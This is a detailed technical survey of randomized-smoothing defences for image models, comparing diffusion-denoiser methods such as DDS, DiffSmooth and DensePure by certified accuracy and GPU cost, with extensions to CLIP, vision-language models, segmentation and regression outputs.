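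Lei and colleagues' *Robust Representation Consistency Model*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, applies the idea behind consistency models to representations of images instead of the images themselves. Pretraining uses two versions of a photograph from neighbouring points on the same noising path, one slightly noisier than the other. The network is trained to give them nearly the same representation, and to give other photographs different ones. Because neighbouring pairs overlap along the path, matching them links the representation of a very noisy image to that of the clean original. Fine-tuning with labels then produces a classifier that labels a noisy image in one pass.

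Because Lei and colleagues' network outputs a description of the image instead of pixels, it needs no counterpart to the second half of the U-Net and can leave out the detail that one-shot denoising gets wrong.

They report that their model beats diffusion-based methods on ImageNet by 5.3 points of certified accuracy on average and by up to 11.6 at larger radii, while reducing inference compute by a factor of 85 on average. The speedup over basic DDS was smaller. In their A800 timings, with 10,000 noise samples for each method, the new model was 39 times as fast as one-shot DDS with a small classifier, and it would have been about 52 times as fast if the DDS run had used BEiT-large at 512×512. The average of 85 presumably includes slower diffusion-based methods.

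The new pretraining saves little time compared with ordinary randomized smoothing, since a noise-trained classifier without a denoiser needed only 8 seconds per 10,000 samples in the same tests. It brings the running time back to what it was before smoothing methods used diffusion models, and its contribution is higher accuracy at that speed.

### When the training pays for itself

The break-even number of certificates is the training time divided by the GPU time saved on each one. Jang and colleagues' method is a good example because they report its training time on an A6000, the GPU model on which Zhang and colleagues measured the denoiser's speed.

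If the classifiers run at the same speed per operation as the denoiser, which takes 55 milliseconds per pass, a certificate with 10,000 noise samples would take 12.2 minutes on an A6000 with BEiT-large and 9.7 minutes with the smaller transformer. At a saving of 2.5 minutes each, it would take about 4,900 certificates at one noise level to make up for the 204 hours of training. This estimate favors training, because an off-the-shelf classifier of the same size would save as much time without it.

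Using the higher accuracy to reduce the number of samples saves more compute. With 1,000 samples at σ = 0.5, CERTIFY returns a radius of at least 1.0 if no more than 9 votes go to other labels. An image with a true radius of about 1.17 has an even chance of meeting this condition. Interpolating between the published results at radii 1.0 and 1.5 suggests that the fine-tuned classifier would certify about 57% of images at radius 1.0 with 1,000 samples. DDS and BEiT-large reached 54.3% with 10,000. Each certificate would take 1 minute instead of 12.2, and after about 1,100 certificates the compute saved would equal the compute used for training.

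Off-the-shelf DDS can also use 1,000 samples, and by the same interpolation it would certify about 51%. A user who can accept a loss of 3 points therefore saves nearly as much compute with no training. At a fixed number of samples, the 204 GPU-hours of training add about 6 points of certified accuracy.

The table compares these figures with those for the two methods that remove the denoiser. The row for Lei and colleagues shows how many certificates it would take to save as much compute as each 1,000 GPU-hours of pretraining and fine-tuning uses.

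| Method | Training | Time per certificate with DDS | Time after training | Certificates to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained BEiT-large, no denoiser (A100) | about 63 GPU-hours | 7.8 min | 20 s | about 500 |
| Confidence-aware fine-tuning, 10,000 samples (A6000) | 204 GPU-hours | 12.2 min | 9.7 min | about 4,900 |
| Confidence-aware fine-tuning, 1,000 samples (A6000) | 204 GPU-hours | 12.2 min | 1.0 min | about 1,100 |
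| Representation consistency model (A800) | each 1,000 GPU-hours | 3.9 min | 6 s | about 15,900 |

Each of the first three rows covers one noise level, so a system that uses three levels would need three times the training. Someone who evaluates a single classifier on 1,000 images will rarely save as much compute as new pretraining uses. If pretrained weights are already published, the user needs only fine-tuning or no training at all.

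A deployed system that runs PREDICT with 100 noise samples saves a hundredth as much GPU time on each prediction. Removing the denoiser with Lei and colleagues' model would save about 2.3 seconds of A800 time per prediction, so offsetting 1,000 GPU-hours of training would take 1.6 million predictions. A busy image service could make that many within days.

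## Larger models and tasks other than image classification

The denoiser in DDS uses the same amount of compute regardless of which network follows it. It accounts for almost all of the total compute with a ResNet-50, but would account for less than a fifth with a 20-billion-parameter vision model. The number of noise samples also changes for tasks whose output isn't a single label, ranging from 100 for a segmentation map to about a million for a reconstructed image.

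### How the bill grows with the model

A vision transformer performs roughly one multiply–accumulate per parameter for each token. A transformer that turns a 224×224 image into 257 tokens (256 patches and one label token) would need about 4.4 billion parameters to match the denoiser's 1,120 billion multiply–accumulates per pass. With 1,025 tokens, as in BEiT-large at 512×512, it would need about 1.1 billion parameters.

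The last two rows below describe hypothetical transformers with 257 tokens, and their operation counts leave out attention. The times assume that each operation takes as long as in the earlier estimate of 47 milliseconds per DDS sample on an A100.

| Classifier | Multiply–accumulates per classifier pass | With the denoiser | Operations for $N = 10{,}000$ | Denoiser's share | Time per certificate |
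|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4 billion | 1,124 billion | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 99.6% | 5.9 min |
| BEiT-large at 512×512 | 362 billion | 1,482 billion | 3.0 × 10¹⁶ | 76% | 7.8 min |
| 5 billion parameters | 1,285 billion | 2,405 billion | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | 47% | 13 min |
| 20 billion parameters | 5,140 billion | 6,260 billion | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 18% | 33 min |

The classifier's arithmetic grows by a factor of about 1,300 from the first row to the last, but the certificate's grows by a factor of less than 6. Denoising is still about half of the certificate's arithmetic at 5 billion parameters, and it becomes a minor share only when the model is much larger or processes many more tokens.

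The best way to save compute also changes with model size. With the 20-billion-parameter model, even a denoiser that used no compute would save only 18% of the total. Running the classifier five times on each denoised image, which adds little compute with a ResNet-50, would multiply the total by more than four. Reducing $N$ saves the same proportion with any model.

In *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023) timed six image encoders, without a denoiser, from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text descriptions. On an RTX 2080 Ti, 100,000 passes took 35 seconds with an encoder that cuts the image into 32×32-pixel patches and 146.5 seconds with one that uses 16×16-pixel patches. The second encoder has about as many parameters but processes four times as many patches. The slowest of the six took 578.5 seconds,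 or about 58 seconds per 10,000 passes. The DDS denoiser took 553 seconds for 10,000 passes on the faster A6000, so it would account for at least 90% of the combined time with any of these encoders.

### Denoising in front of a foundation model

Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, put the standard ImageNet diffusion model in front of DINOv2, a vision foundation model whose image features serve many tasks. They trained a separate output head for each of four tasks on three data sets:

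- classification and segmentation on PascalVOC
- depth estimation on NYU-Depth
- image retrieval on the Revisited Oxford buildings data set

They denoised images at diffusion step 10 (low noise) or step 396 (high noise). On the standard linear schedule, these correspond to σ of about 0.02 and 1.0.

The attacks could change each colour value by up to 3 brightness levels out of 255. The simplest was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction that increases the model's error. The other two were MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to these adjustments, and SIA, which also applies random transformations to the image. Belousov and colleagues strengthened each attack by including the denoiser in the calculation. The table gives some of their results for the smallest DINOv2 model. Higher values are better, except for depth error.

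| Attack | Denoising in the defence | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation overlap (%) | Depth error | Retrieval precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 94.9 | 79.3 | 0.55 | 84.5 |
| None | Low noise | 95.5 | 79.0 | 0.58 | 83.8 |
| None | High noise | 80.6 | 61.3 | 0.79 | 62.0 |
| PGD | None | 0.0 | 10.5 | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| PGD | Low noise | 46.3 | 54.6 | 1.4 | 81.7 |
| PGD through low-noise denoiser | Low noise | 0.0 | 12.4 | 6.1 | 0.5 |
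| PGD | High noise | 79.4 | 61.5 | 0.8 | 64.6 |
| PGD through high-noise denoiser | High noise | 64.5 | 52.4 | 1.1 | 54.6 |

Low-noise denoising costs almost nothing on clean images but fails once the attacker takes it into account. High-noise denoising holds up much better but does a lot of damage when there is no attack. Larger DINOv2 models didn't avoid this. Across the three sizes, high noise reduced clean performance by 14–15% for classification, 18–23% for segmentation and 24–27% for retrieval, and increased depth error by 44–57%. (The paper's summary gives a range of 14–33% for the first three tasks, but the largest loss in its results is 27%.)

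In tests by Belousov and colleagues, an attack through the high-noise denoiser cut accuracy from 80.6% to 64.5%, though they describe high-noise denoising as remarkably effective against every attack they tried. Each attack step used only one random draw of noise, and an attacker who averages over several draws can usually do better.

These results measure accuracy under particular attacks. The paper reports no vote over noise samples and no certified radius. The losses in clean accuracy may overstate the harm to a smoothed classifier, because a majority vote can give the right label even if many individual noisy copies get the wrong one. Even a full certificate at this noise level wouldn't cover every attack in the test. A change of 3 brightness levels in every colour value of a 224×224 image has an $\ell_2$ norm of 4.6, while the largest radius that 10,000 samples can certify at σ = 1.0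 is 3.2.

### Certifying CLIP when the prompts change

CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does the same with a text prompt for each class, such as "a picture of a ship". It predicts the class whose prompt embedding has the largest dot product with the image embedding. A user can therefore create a new classifier by writing new prompts, but certificates for the old prompts don't apply to it.

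Nirala and colleagues tested three ways to avoid repeating the full certification for each new set of prompts, using plain smoothing with 100,000 noise samples. The first adapts the incremental certification described earlier, but uses old sets of prompts instead of the auxiliary network. It searches for an old set that gives different labels from the new set on less than 1% of 10,000 stored noise samples. If it finds none, it runs the full certification.

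This saved little computation on ImageNet. For one of the CLIP transformers, the speedup was 2.18× at σ = 0.12 but only 1.02× at σ = 1.0, because CLIP's labels become erratic at high noise and few old prompts match the new one. The printed algorithm uses the same samples to pick the closest of 70 old prompts and to bound its disagreement with the new one. It doesn't correct for that choice, so the stated failure probability doesn't strictly hold.

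The second method is simpler and much faster. The image embeddings don't depend on the prompts, so Nirala and colleagues saved all 100,000 and compared them with the new text embeddings. With CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, this cut the time for a new set of prompts from 67 seconds to 1.44 seconds, a 46-fold speedup, and gave exactly the same radius. The speedup for the slowest encoder was about 1,000-fold. The first certificate for each image still takes the full time, and the stored embeddings use 205 megabytes per image at each noise level.

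The third method replaces the stored embeddings with a multivariate normal distribution fitted to them. It needs 8.4 megabytes per image and is 137 times as fast as computing a full certificate, but it is a heuristic and sometimes returned a larger radius than the real certificate. Lowering the estimate of $p_A$ by 1% prevented this in the tests, although nothing guarantees that it always will.

Caching would save even more with DDS, because changing the prompts doesn't change the denoised images or their embeddings. For 10,000 noise samples, embeddings with 512 numbers take up about 10 megabytes, compared with 2 gigabytes for the denoised images. Reusing the embeddings would save about 6 minutes of denoising on an A100 for each new set of prompts. The guarantee holds separately for each set, provided the user doesn't choose the prompts by looking at their results on these samples.

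Nirala and colleagues also found that CLIP is not very robust without a denoiser. They measured radii after CLIP's preprocessing, which rescales the colour values, and reported that certification on the original scale was very limited.

*Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion denoiser with CLIP. The denoiser comes from a text-to-image system, so it can handle subjects outside ImageNet. It is a super-resolution model, the part of some image generators that turns a small picture into a larger one. Popular systems such as Stable Diffusion don't work here because they denoise a compressed representation, while smoothing adds noise to the pixels.

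A super-resolution diffusion model normally takes two inputs, a noisy large image and an enlarged version of the small one. Choi and colleagues use the same noisy image for both, but label the second with a later diffusion step, as if it contained more noise. They found that using the later step was crucial for good denoising. Each noise sample needs one pass through this model, just as it needs one denoiser pass in basic DDS.

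The method can also generate a few example images from the class names and fine-tune both networks on them. Choi and colleagues report that it preserves CLIP's accuracy on clean images and has higher robust accuracy at radius 1.0 than an earlier method that fine-tuned on the whole ImageNet training set.

### Models that answer in text

A model that writes sentences can express the same answer in many ways, so counting identical outputs would almost never produce a majority. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* therefore uses a second model to sort the answers into classes before the vote. The experiments apply plain smoothing, without a denoiser, to LLaVA 1.6, an open model that answers questions about images. Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, classifies each answer to a harmful request as harmful or harmless. The certificate covers the majority class, for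 example guaranteeing that a small change to the image can't make most answers harmful. It doesn't cover the wording of the answers or changes to the text prompt.

On four A100s, certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 noise samples and 38 seconds with 1,000. The 1,000-sample run used 152 milliseconds of GPU time per sample, so a DDS denoiser at 36 milliseconds per pass would add about a quarter to that time. With 100 samples, the average certified radius was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 samples and about half the radius with 10,000.

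The judge's mistakes matter too. If it misjudges a share $\epsilon$ of all answers and gives the majority verdict with probability at least $q$, the true share of such answers is at least

$$p = \frac{q - \epsilon}{1 - 2\epsilon}$$

The paper concludes that ignoring the errors is safe because $p$ is at least as large as $q$ for any $q$ above one half and $\epsilon$ below one half. But the formula assumes that the judge makes both kinds of mistake equally often. Suppose the judge labels 40% of harmful answers as harmless and never labels a harmless answer as harmful. A model that gives harmful answers 60% of the time would then get harmless verdicts 64% of the time. The certificate would be correct about the verdicts, but it would be misleading because most of the answers are harmful.

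### One label for every pixel

Segmentation assigns a label to each pixel, such as "road" or "pedestrian". One set of noise samples is enough for the whole image, since each pass through the network labels every pixel. But a few uncertain pixels could reduce the radius for the whole image to almost zero, and the chance of at least one false certificate rises with the number of pixels.

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) introduces a method that addresses both problems. It tests whether each pixel's top label receives more than a set share of the votes, often 75%. Pixels that fail get no label, and all the others get the same radius, which is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(0.75)$, or about 0.67σ, for a 75% threshold. A statistical correction keeps the chance of any false certificate in the image below a chosen limit.

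The correction adds few samples. At a failure probability of 0.001, a single label needs at least 25 unanimous votes to pass the 75% threshold. An image of 1024×2048 pixels has about 2.1 million labels, but 75 unanimous votes are enough because the minimum grows only with the logarithm of the number of pixels. However, the correction leaves less room for disagreement. With 100 samples, a single label can pass with up to 11 dissenting votes, while the first pixel to pass in the large image can have at most 2.

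Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models*, combined this method with the standard ImageNet denoiser. They used 100 noise samples, plus 10 to choose the labels, which would take about 4 seconds of denoising on an A100. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, they compared an off-the-shelf transformer behind the denoiser with a noise-trained network without one:

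| Stated σ | Correct certified pixels, noise-trained network | Correct certified pixels, denoiser and transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 88% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 65% |
| 1.0 | 6% | 47% |

The first network was trained only on noise of 0.25, which helps explain both its lead at that level and its collapse at higher ones. This paper's radii probably need to be halved for comparison with ImageNet results, because the paper matches σ = 1.0 with diffusion step 258, which corresponds to σ = 0.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

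In a test with the noise-trained segmentation network, adding the denoiser raised the time for the largest images from 93 to 131 seconds. Denoising took less than a third of the total, even though the segmentation network is much smaller than a multi-billion-parameter model. The segmentation network worked on the full image, while the denoiser worked on a copy reduced to 256×256 pixels, which saves compute but loses detail. With an ordinary segmentation network at σ = 0.25, certified accuracy on Cityscapes was 58% when the network processed the denoised images at full size and 78% when it processed them at a quarter of the width and height.

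At σ = 1.0, multi-step denoising took up to 258 denoiser passes per noise sample and reduced the transformer's accuracy from 47% to 29%. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) also uses a diffusion denoiser and 100 noise samples per image, and reports certified overlap with the correct regions.

### Numbers, boxes and embeddings

For a numerical output, such as the distance to an object, smoothing can use the median over the noisy copies, because a few extreme outputs affect it much less than they affect the average. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ keeps the median between the $\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)$ quantiles of the original outputs, by the same argument that gives the usual radius. For $\varepsilon = \sigma$, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles.

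At a failure probability of 0.001, bounding both percentiles takes at least 44 samples if the model outputs a single number, and at least 107 if it outputs a 224×224 depth map and both must be bounded at every pixel. More samples bring the bounds closer to the true percentiles, but the guaranteed range can't be narrower than the gap between those percentiles. If the outputs vary widely under noise, the certificate will therefore be weak however large $N$ is.

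Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, cover outputs that have a useful measure of distance, including bounding boxes, images and embeddings. The certificate states how far the output can move when the input changes by a given amount. They used no denoiser. The method works as follows:

1. Run the network on $n$ noisy copies and choose the output with the smallest median distance to the others.
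2. Check that choice with another $n$ copies.
3. Run $m$ more copies and measure how far each output is from the chosen one.
4. Find the distance that contains a high enough share of these outputs and multiply it by 3 to get the guaranteed limit.

The factor of 3 comes from the triangle inequality and the approximate choice of centre. It rises to 10 for cosine distance, a common way to compare embeddings, so a certificate for image retrieval would be looser.

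The required share rises quickly with the size of the perturbation. In the main settings, it is about 87% for σ and 98% for 2σ, before an allowance for sampling error. With $m = 10{,}000$ samples, that allowance limits certificates to perturbations of about 2.0σ, compared with 3.2σ for a single label. A million samples raise the limit to 2.8σ. An exact binomial bound on the required percentile would raise it to about 3.1σ with only 10,000 samples. Much of the need for extra samples therefore comes from the loose statistical bound.

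Kumar and Goldstein used $n = 10{,}000$ and $m = 1{,}000{,}000$ by default, but $n = 5{,}000$ and $m = 10{,}000$ for a face detector. Certifying each example took 1 to 3 minutes on an RTX 2080 Ti. Denoising the face detector's 20,000 samples with the DDS denoiser would add about 12 minutes per example on an A100, or about 10 hours at the default setting.

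## What extra compute buys in certified accuracy on ImageNet

DensePure uses about 310 times the compute of DDS and raises certified accuracy on ImageNet by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the radius. Replacing a ResNet-50 with BEiT-large in basic DDS gains 22 points at radius 0.5 and 12 at radius 2.0 for about a third more compute. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images also comes within a few points of DensePure, with no extra passes. These comparisons are rough because published scores for the same DDS system differ by up to 12 points.

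### The published results

The table gives certified accuracy in percent, at the best noise level for each radius. Clean accuracy is certified accuracy at radius 0, the share of unaltered images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly without abstaining. The pass counts are per certificate and exclude the small first batch used to pick the label.

| Method | Classifier | Training for smoothing | N | Denoiser passes | Classifier passes | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
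|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain smoothing | ResNet-50 | Noisy images | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 66.4 | 48.6 | 37.0 | 25.4 | 18.4 | 10.4 |
| Plain smoothing | ResNet-50 | Adversarial noisy images | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 66.6 | 52.6 | 42.2 | 34.6 | 25.2 | 18.8 |
| DDS | ResNet-50 | None | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 67.4 | 49.0 | 33.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 8.0 |
| DiffSmooth | ResNet-50 | Adversarial noisy images | 10,000 | 10,000 | 210,000 | 66.2 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 39.6 | 31.0 | 22.4 |
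| Plain smoothing | BEiT-large | Noisy images | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 82.0 | 70.2 | 51.8 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 17.0 |
| DDS, original result | BEiT-large | None | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| DDS, DensePure's re-run | BEiT-large | None | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 82.0 | 74.0 | 59.8 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 19.0 |
| DiffSmooth, fewer samples | BEiT-large | Noisy images | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 83.0 | 75.6 | 60.0 | 40.1 | 34.9 | – |
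| DiffSmooth | BEiT-large | Noisy images | 10,000 | 10,000 | 210,000 | 83.8 | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 24.8 |
| DensePure | BEiT-large | None | 10,000 | 4,000,000 | 400,000 | 84.0 | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |
| Confidence-aware fine-tuning (2024) | ViT, 87 million parameters | Denoised images | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 81.1 | 71.9 | 60.1 | 46.4 | 39.4 | – |
| Covariate-shift training (2025) | BEiT-v2 base | Denoiser's worst errors | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | – | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

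Zhang and colleagues mostly used 500 images for the ResNet-50 tests, the noise-trained BEiT-large and DiffSmooth. Xiao and colleagues also used 500 for DensePure and their re-run of DDS. The original DDS result and the 2024 fine-tuning result cover 1,000 images, and the 2025 result covers only 100.

DensePure has the highest certified accuracy at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, and the 2025 training method has the highest at 1.5 and 3.0. The 2025 scores come from 100 images, so their standard error is up to 5 percentage points. Lei and colleagues' model, which needs no denoiser, may also rank near the top, because it reportedly outperforms diffusion-based methods.

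### What an extra GPU-hour buys

The next table compares pairs of systems, using the A100 times estimated earlier. The last two columns show the extra GPU time for each additional image certified, calculated by dividing the extra time per certificate by the gain in certified accuracy.

| Change | Extra time per certificate | Gain at 0.5 (points) | Gain at 2.0 (points) | Time per additional image at 0.5 | Time per additional image at 2.0 |
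|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS: ResNet-50 to BEiT-large | 1.9 min | 22.1 | 12.1 | 9 min | 16 min |
| Noise-trained BEiT-large to DiffSmooth with 2,000 samples | 1.2 min | 5.4 | 2.9 | 22 min | 41 min |
| DDS (re-run) to DiffSmooth with 10,000 samples | 5 min | 3.2 | 6.6 | 2.6 h | 1.3 h |
| DDS (re-run) to DensePure | 41 h | 3.8 | 11.2 | 1,080 h | 370 h |
| DiffSmooth with 10,000 samples to DensePure | 41 h | 0.6 | 4.6 | 6,800 h | 890 h |

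On 1,000 test images, DDS certifies 310 at radius 2.0 in 130 GPU-hours, or 25 GPU-minutes per certified image. DensePure certifies 112 more at that radius but takes about 41,000 more GPU-hours, or about 370 GPU-hours per additional image.

Of the options in the table, a larger classifier adds by far the most certified accuracy per unit of extra compute. DensePure adds the least, and even less when compared with DiffSmooth, which already achieves most of the same gain. At radius 0.5, the two differ by 0.6 points, or three images out of 500, so the figure of 6,800 hours mainly reflects the lack of a measurable gain there.

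DensePure's extra passes raise certified accuracy more at large radii. Its gains over the re-run of DDS are 3.8 points at radius 0.5, 7.2 at 1.0, 7.6 at 1.5, 11.2 at 2.0 and 6.8 at 3.0, an average of 7.3. DensePure uses 310 times the compute, a little more than eight doublings, so each doubling adds about 0.5 points at radius 0.5 and 1.4 at radius 2.0. Further doublings are unlikely to add as much, because certified accuracy had nearly levelled off at 40 inner votes.

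Taking more noise samples also adds little certified accuracy for the compute it uses. At σ = 0.5 and radius 1.0, an image needs a true radius of about 1.045 to have an even chance of being certified with 10,000 samples, and about 1.014 with 100,000. Interpolating between the original DDS results at radii 1.0 and 1.5 suggests that roughly 1% of images have a true radius between 1.014 and 1.045. The extra samples would take 70 minutes per certificate, or about 120 GPU-hours for each additional image certified.

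These figures exclude training. DiffSmooth needs about 63 A100-hours of fine-tuning for each noise level. Spread over 1,000 certificates, that adds about 4 minutes to each and nearly doubles the time per additional image in the third row. DensePure needs no training, so it can be used with a classifier that the user can't modify. However, each certificate requires 400,000 calls to the classifier, 40 times as many as DDS, which matters if the user pays for access.

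### One noise level for all radii

The main table reports results at the best noise level σ for each radius, so no system with a single σ can match all of these results. For DiffSmooth, the table also uses the best level of the second noise for each radius.

Fixing σ at 1.0 changes the ranking. In the table below, DiffSmooth uses σ′ = 0.5 throughout, its best setting at radius 2.0.

| System at σ = 1.0 | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
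|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS, original result | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| DDS, DensePure's re-run | 64.6 | 57.8 | 49.2 | 40.6 | 31.0 | 19.0 |
| DiffSmooth | 61.4 | 55.8 | 49.2 | 43.0 | 37.6 | 22.6 |
| Confidence-aware fine-tuning | 66.2 | 60.7 | 54.0 | 46.4 | 39.4 | – |
| DensePure | 67.8 | 61.4 | 55.6 | 50.0 | 42.2 | 25.8 |

DensePure now leads DiffSmooth by 3 to 7 points, compared with 0 to 5 in the main table. DiffSmooth does no better than the re-run of DDS at radii up to 1.0. For a user who needs one system for all radii up to 2.0, the case for considering DensePure is therefore somewhat stronger than in the usual comparison.

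The fine-tuned classifier of Jang and colleagues comes within 1 to 4 points of DensePure's certified accuracy at every radius both report, with one denoiser pass per noise sample. Training it takes about as much compute as three or four DensePure certificates. The two classifiers differ in size and pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, but DensePure is hard to justify when the user can train the classifier.

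### How much the denoiser contributes

Unlike earlier certified defences, DDS used a diffusion model and a much larger classifier than the usual ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues' tests make it possible to separate the effects of these two changes.

| Classifier training | Diffusion denoiser | ResNet-50 at 0.5 | ResNet-50 at 2.0 | BEiT-large at 0.5 | BEiT-large at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes (DDS) | 49.0 | 17.4 | 71.1 | 29.5 |
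| Noisy images | No | 48.6 | 18.4 | 70.2 | 32.0 |
| Noisy images | Yes | 40.6 | 18.6 | 60.2 | 22.0 |
| Noisy images | Yes, with second noise (DiffSmooth) | 57.8 | 28.6 | 77.2 | 37.6 |

(For ResNet-50, the third row takes the better of two noise-trained classifiers at each radius, one of them trained on adversarial images.)

A ResNet-50 with neither a denoiser nor noise training certified only 4% of images at radius 0.5 in Salman and colleagues' test. With either one, a ResNet-50 reaches about 49% and BEiT-large about 70%. The denoiser can therefore replace noise training with nearly the same benefit at this radius. The larger classifier adds about 22 points in both cases.

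With ResNet-50, noise training beats DDS at larger radii, by 4.0 points at radius 1.0, 3.2 at 1.5, 1.0 at 2.0 and 2.4 at 3.0. With BEiT-large, the original DDS result is 2.5 points higher at radius 1.0, but 2.5 points lower at 2.0 and 3.9 lower at 3.0. At a fixed noise level of 0.5, DDS is better at every reported radius, by 1.5 to 2.6 points. Most of these gaps are within sampling error.

The two remedies together do worse than either alone at most radii, but the denoiser helps a lot when DiffSmooth adds some noise back. DiffSmooth's certified accuracy exceeds that of the noise-trained BEiT-large by 7.0 points at radius 0.5, 11.4 at 1.0, 14.6 at 1.5, 5.6 at 2.0 and 7.8 at 3.0. With ResNet-50, the gains are 7 to 11 points over ordinary noise training but only 4 to 7 over adversarial noise training, so the denoiser contributes less when the classifier is already more robust.

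### What is free about "for free"

Carlini and colleagues describe the robustness from DDS as "free" because it requires no training, even for a new noise level. They point out that earlier papers used only three noise levels because of the computation required. But DDS uses more compute at inference. With BEiT-large, a DDS certificate takes more than 20 times as long as one from the noise-trained version.

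Much of the paper's headline gain also comes from the classifier. At radius 0.5, DDS with BEiT-large reaches 71.1% certified accuracy, 14 points above the best earlier result of 57.0%. With a ResNet-50, DDS reaches 49.0%, 8 points below that earlier result. Carlini and colleagues state that DDS outperforms specially trained models up to radius 2.0 on ImageNet, but their own comparison supports this only up to radius 1.0. At radius 1.5, DDS reaches 38.1%, while the ensemble methods Boosting and DRT reach 38.4% and 39.8%. At radius 2.0, DDS reaches 29.5% and DRT reaches 30.4%.

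BEiT-large was also pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a much larger collection of images, while the earlier methods in that comparison used no extra data. Carlini and colleagues mark this difference in their results and examine it on CIFAR-10. They compare a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer pretrained on a larger data set, using the same diffusion model:

| Classifier | Extra data | Fine-tuned on denoised images | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
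|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | No | No | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Vision transformer | Yes | No | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Wide-ResNet | No | Yes | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| Vision transformer | Yes | Yes | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

Without fine-tuning, the transformer leads the Wide-ResNet by 5 to 7 points. After fine-tuning, its lead shrinks to less than 3 points at the two smaller radii, and the Wide-ResNet is slightly ahead at the two larger ones. Extra data therefore seems to help largely by making the classifier more accurate on denoised images, which fine-tuning can also do. The transformer is also larger and has a different design, so data may not explain the whole gap. No similar test separates the effects of data and size on ImageNet, where the classifiers differ much more.

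### Baselines that disagree

The choice of DDS baseline affects nearly every comparison above. Sun and colleagues also ran DDS with BEiT-large for their 2025 work on dual smoothing, so there are three sets of results at σ = 0.5:

| DDS with BEiT-large at σ = 0.5 | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original result (2022) | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 |
| DensePure's re-run (2022) | 77.2 | 71.8 | 59.8 | 47.0 |
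| Dual-smoothing comparison (2025) | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 |

At radius 1.5, the scores range from 34.8% to 47.0%. The re-run in DensePure scores 8.9 points higher than the original result, which is more than the 7.6 points DensePure gains over that re-run. The 2025 figures are much closer to the original result.

The original and the re-run have almost the same clean accuracy, but at radius 1.5 the original certifies 49% of its correctly labeled images and the re-run certifies 61%. That gap is nearly four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The re-run evidently produced more unanimous votes on images that both runs usually label correctly.

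The DensePure preprint of November 2022 states that it uses the same diffusion model and classifier as the original, and it does not explain the difference. Xiao and colleagues published the final version at ICLR 2023 under a slightly different title, and any revised figures there should take precedence over the preprint's.

One possible cause of the gap is image size. Carlini and colleagues report their results for 224×224 images, while the diffusion model takes 256×256. Enlarging an image from the first size to the second raises the norm of the same visible change by about 14%. If the re-run added noise to the larger images without converting the radii, its radius of 1.5 would correspond to about 1.31 on the original scale. Interpolating the original results gives roughly 44% at that radius, which would account for about two thirds of the gap. Comparing the image sizes in the two code bases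 would test this conjecture.

The original and re-run DDS results also differ on CIFAR-10, but in the opposite direction, and image size can't explain this difference. At radius 0.5, DDS certifies 63.0% in the original result and 56.2% in the re-run. DensePure certifies 64.6%, which is 8.4 points above the re-run used in its own comparison but only 1.6 above the original. On ImageNet at radius 1.5, DensePure's gain is 7.6 points over the re-run and 16.5 over the original. The re-runs therefore don't consistently favor DensePure.

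How noise training compares with DDS also depends on which DDS result is the baseline. The noise-trained BEiT-large is about equal to the original DDS result. Compared with the re-run, it is 3.8 points behind at radius 0.5, 8.0 behind at 1.0 and 8.6 behind at 1.5, but 1.0 ahead at 2.0. DiffSmooth's gain over DDS at radius 1.5 likewise falls from 14.9 points to 6.0 when the re-run is the baseline. The finding that a denoiser adds almost nothing beyond noise training is therefore better supported for ResNet-50, where Zhang and colleagues ran both systems themselves, than for BEiT-large, where they copied the DDS figures.

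Some smaller inconsistencies also affect the older baselines:

- **Noise-trained BEiT-large.** Zhang and colleagues' detailed results cover σ = 0.25 and 0.5, with 36.0% at radius 1.5. Their main comparison gives 38.4% at that radius and also has scores at radii 2.0 to 3.0, which are possible only at σ = 1.0 with 10,000 samples. The extra figures probably come from a run at σ = 1.0 whose details are missing. The abstract measures DiffSmooth's gain from 36.0%, which makes it 17.0 points instead of 14.6.
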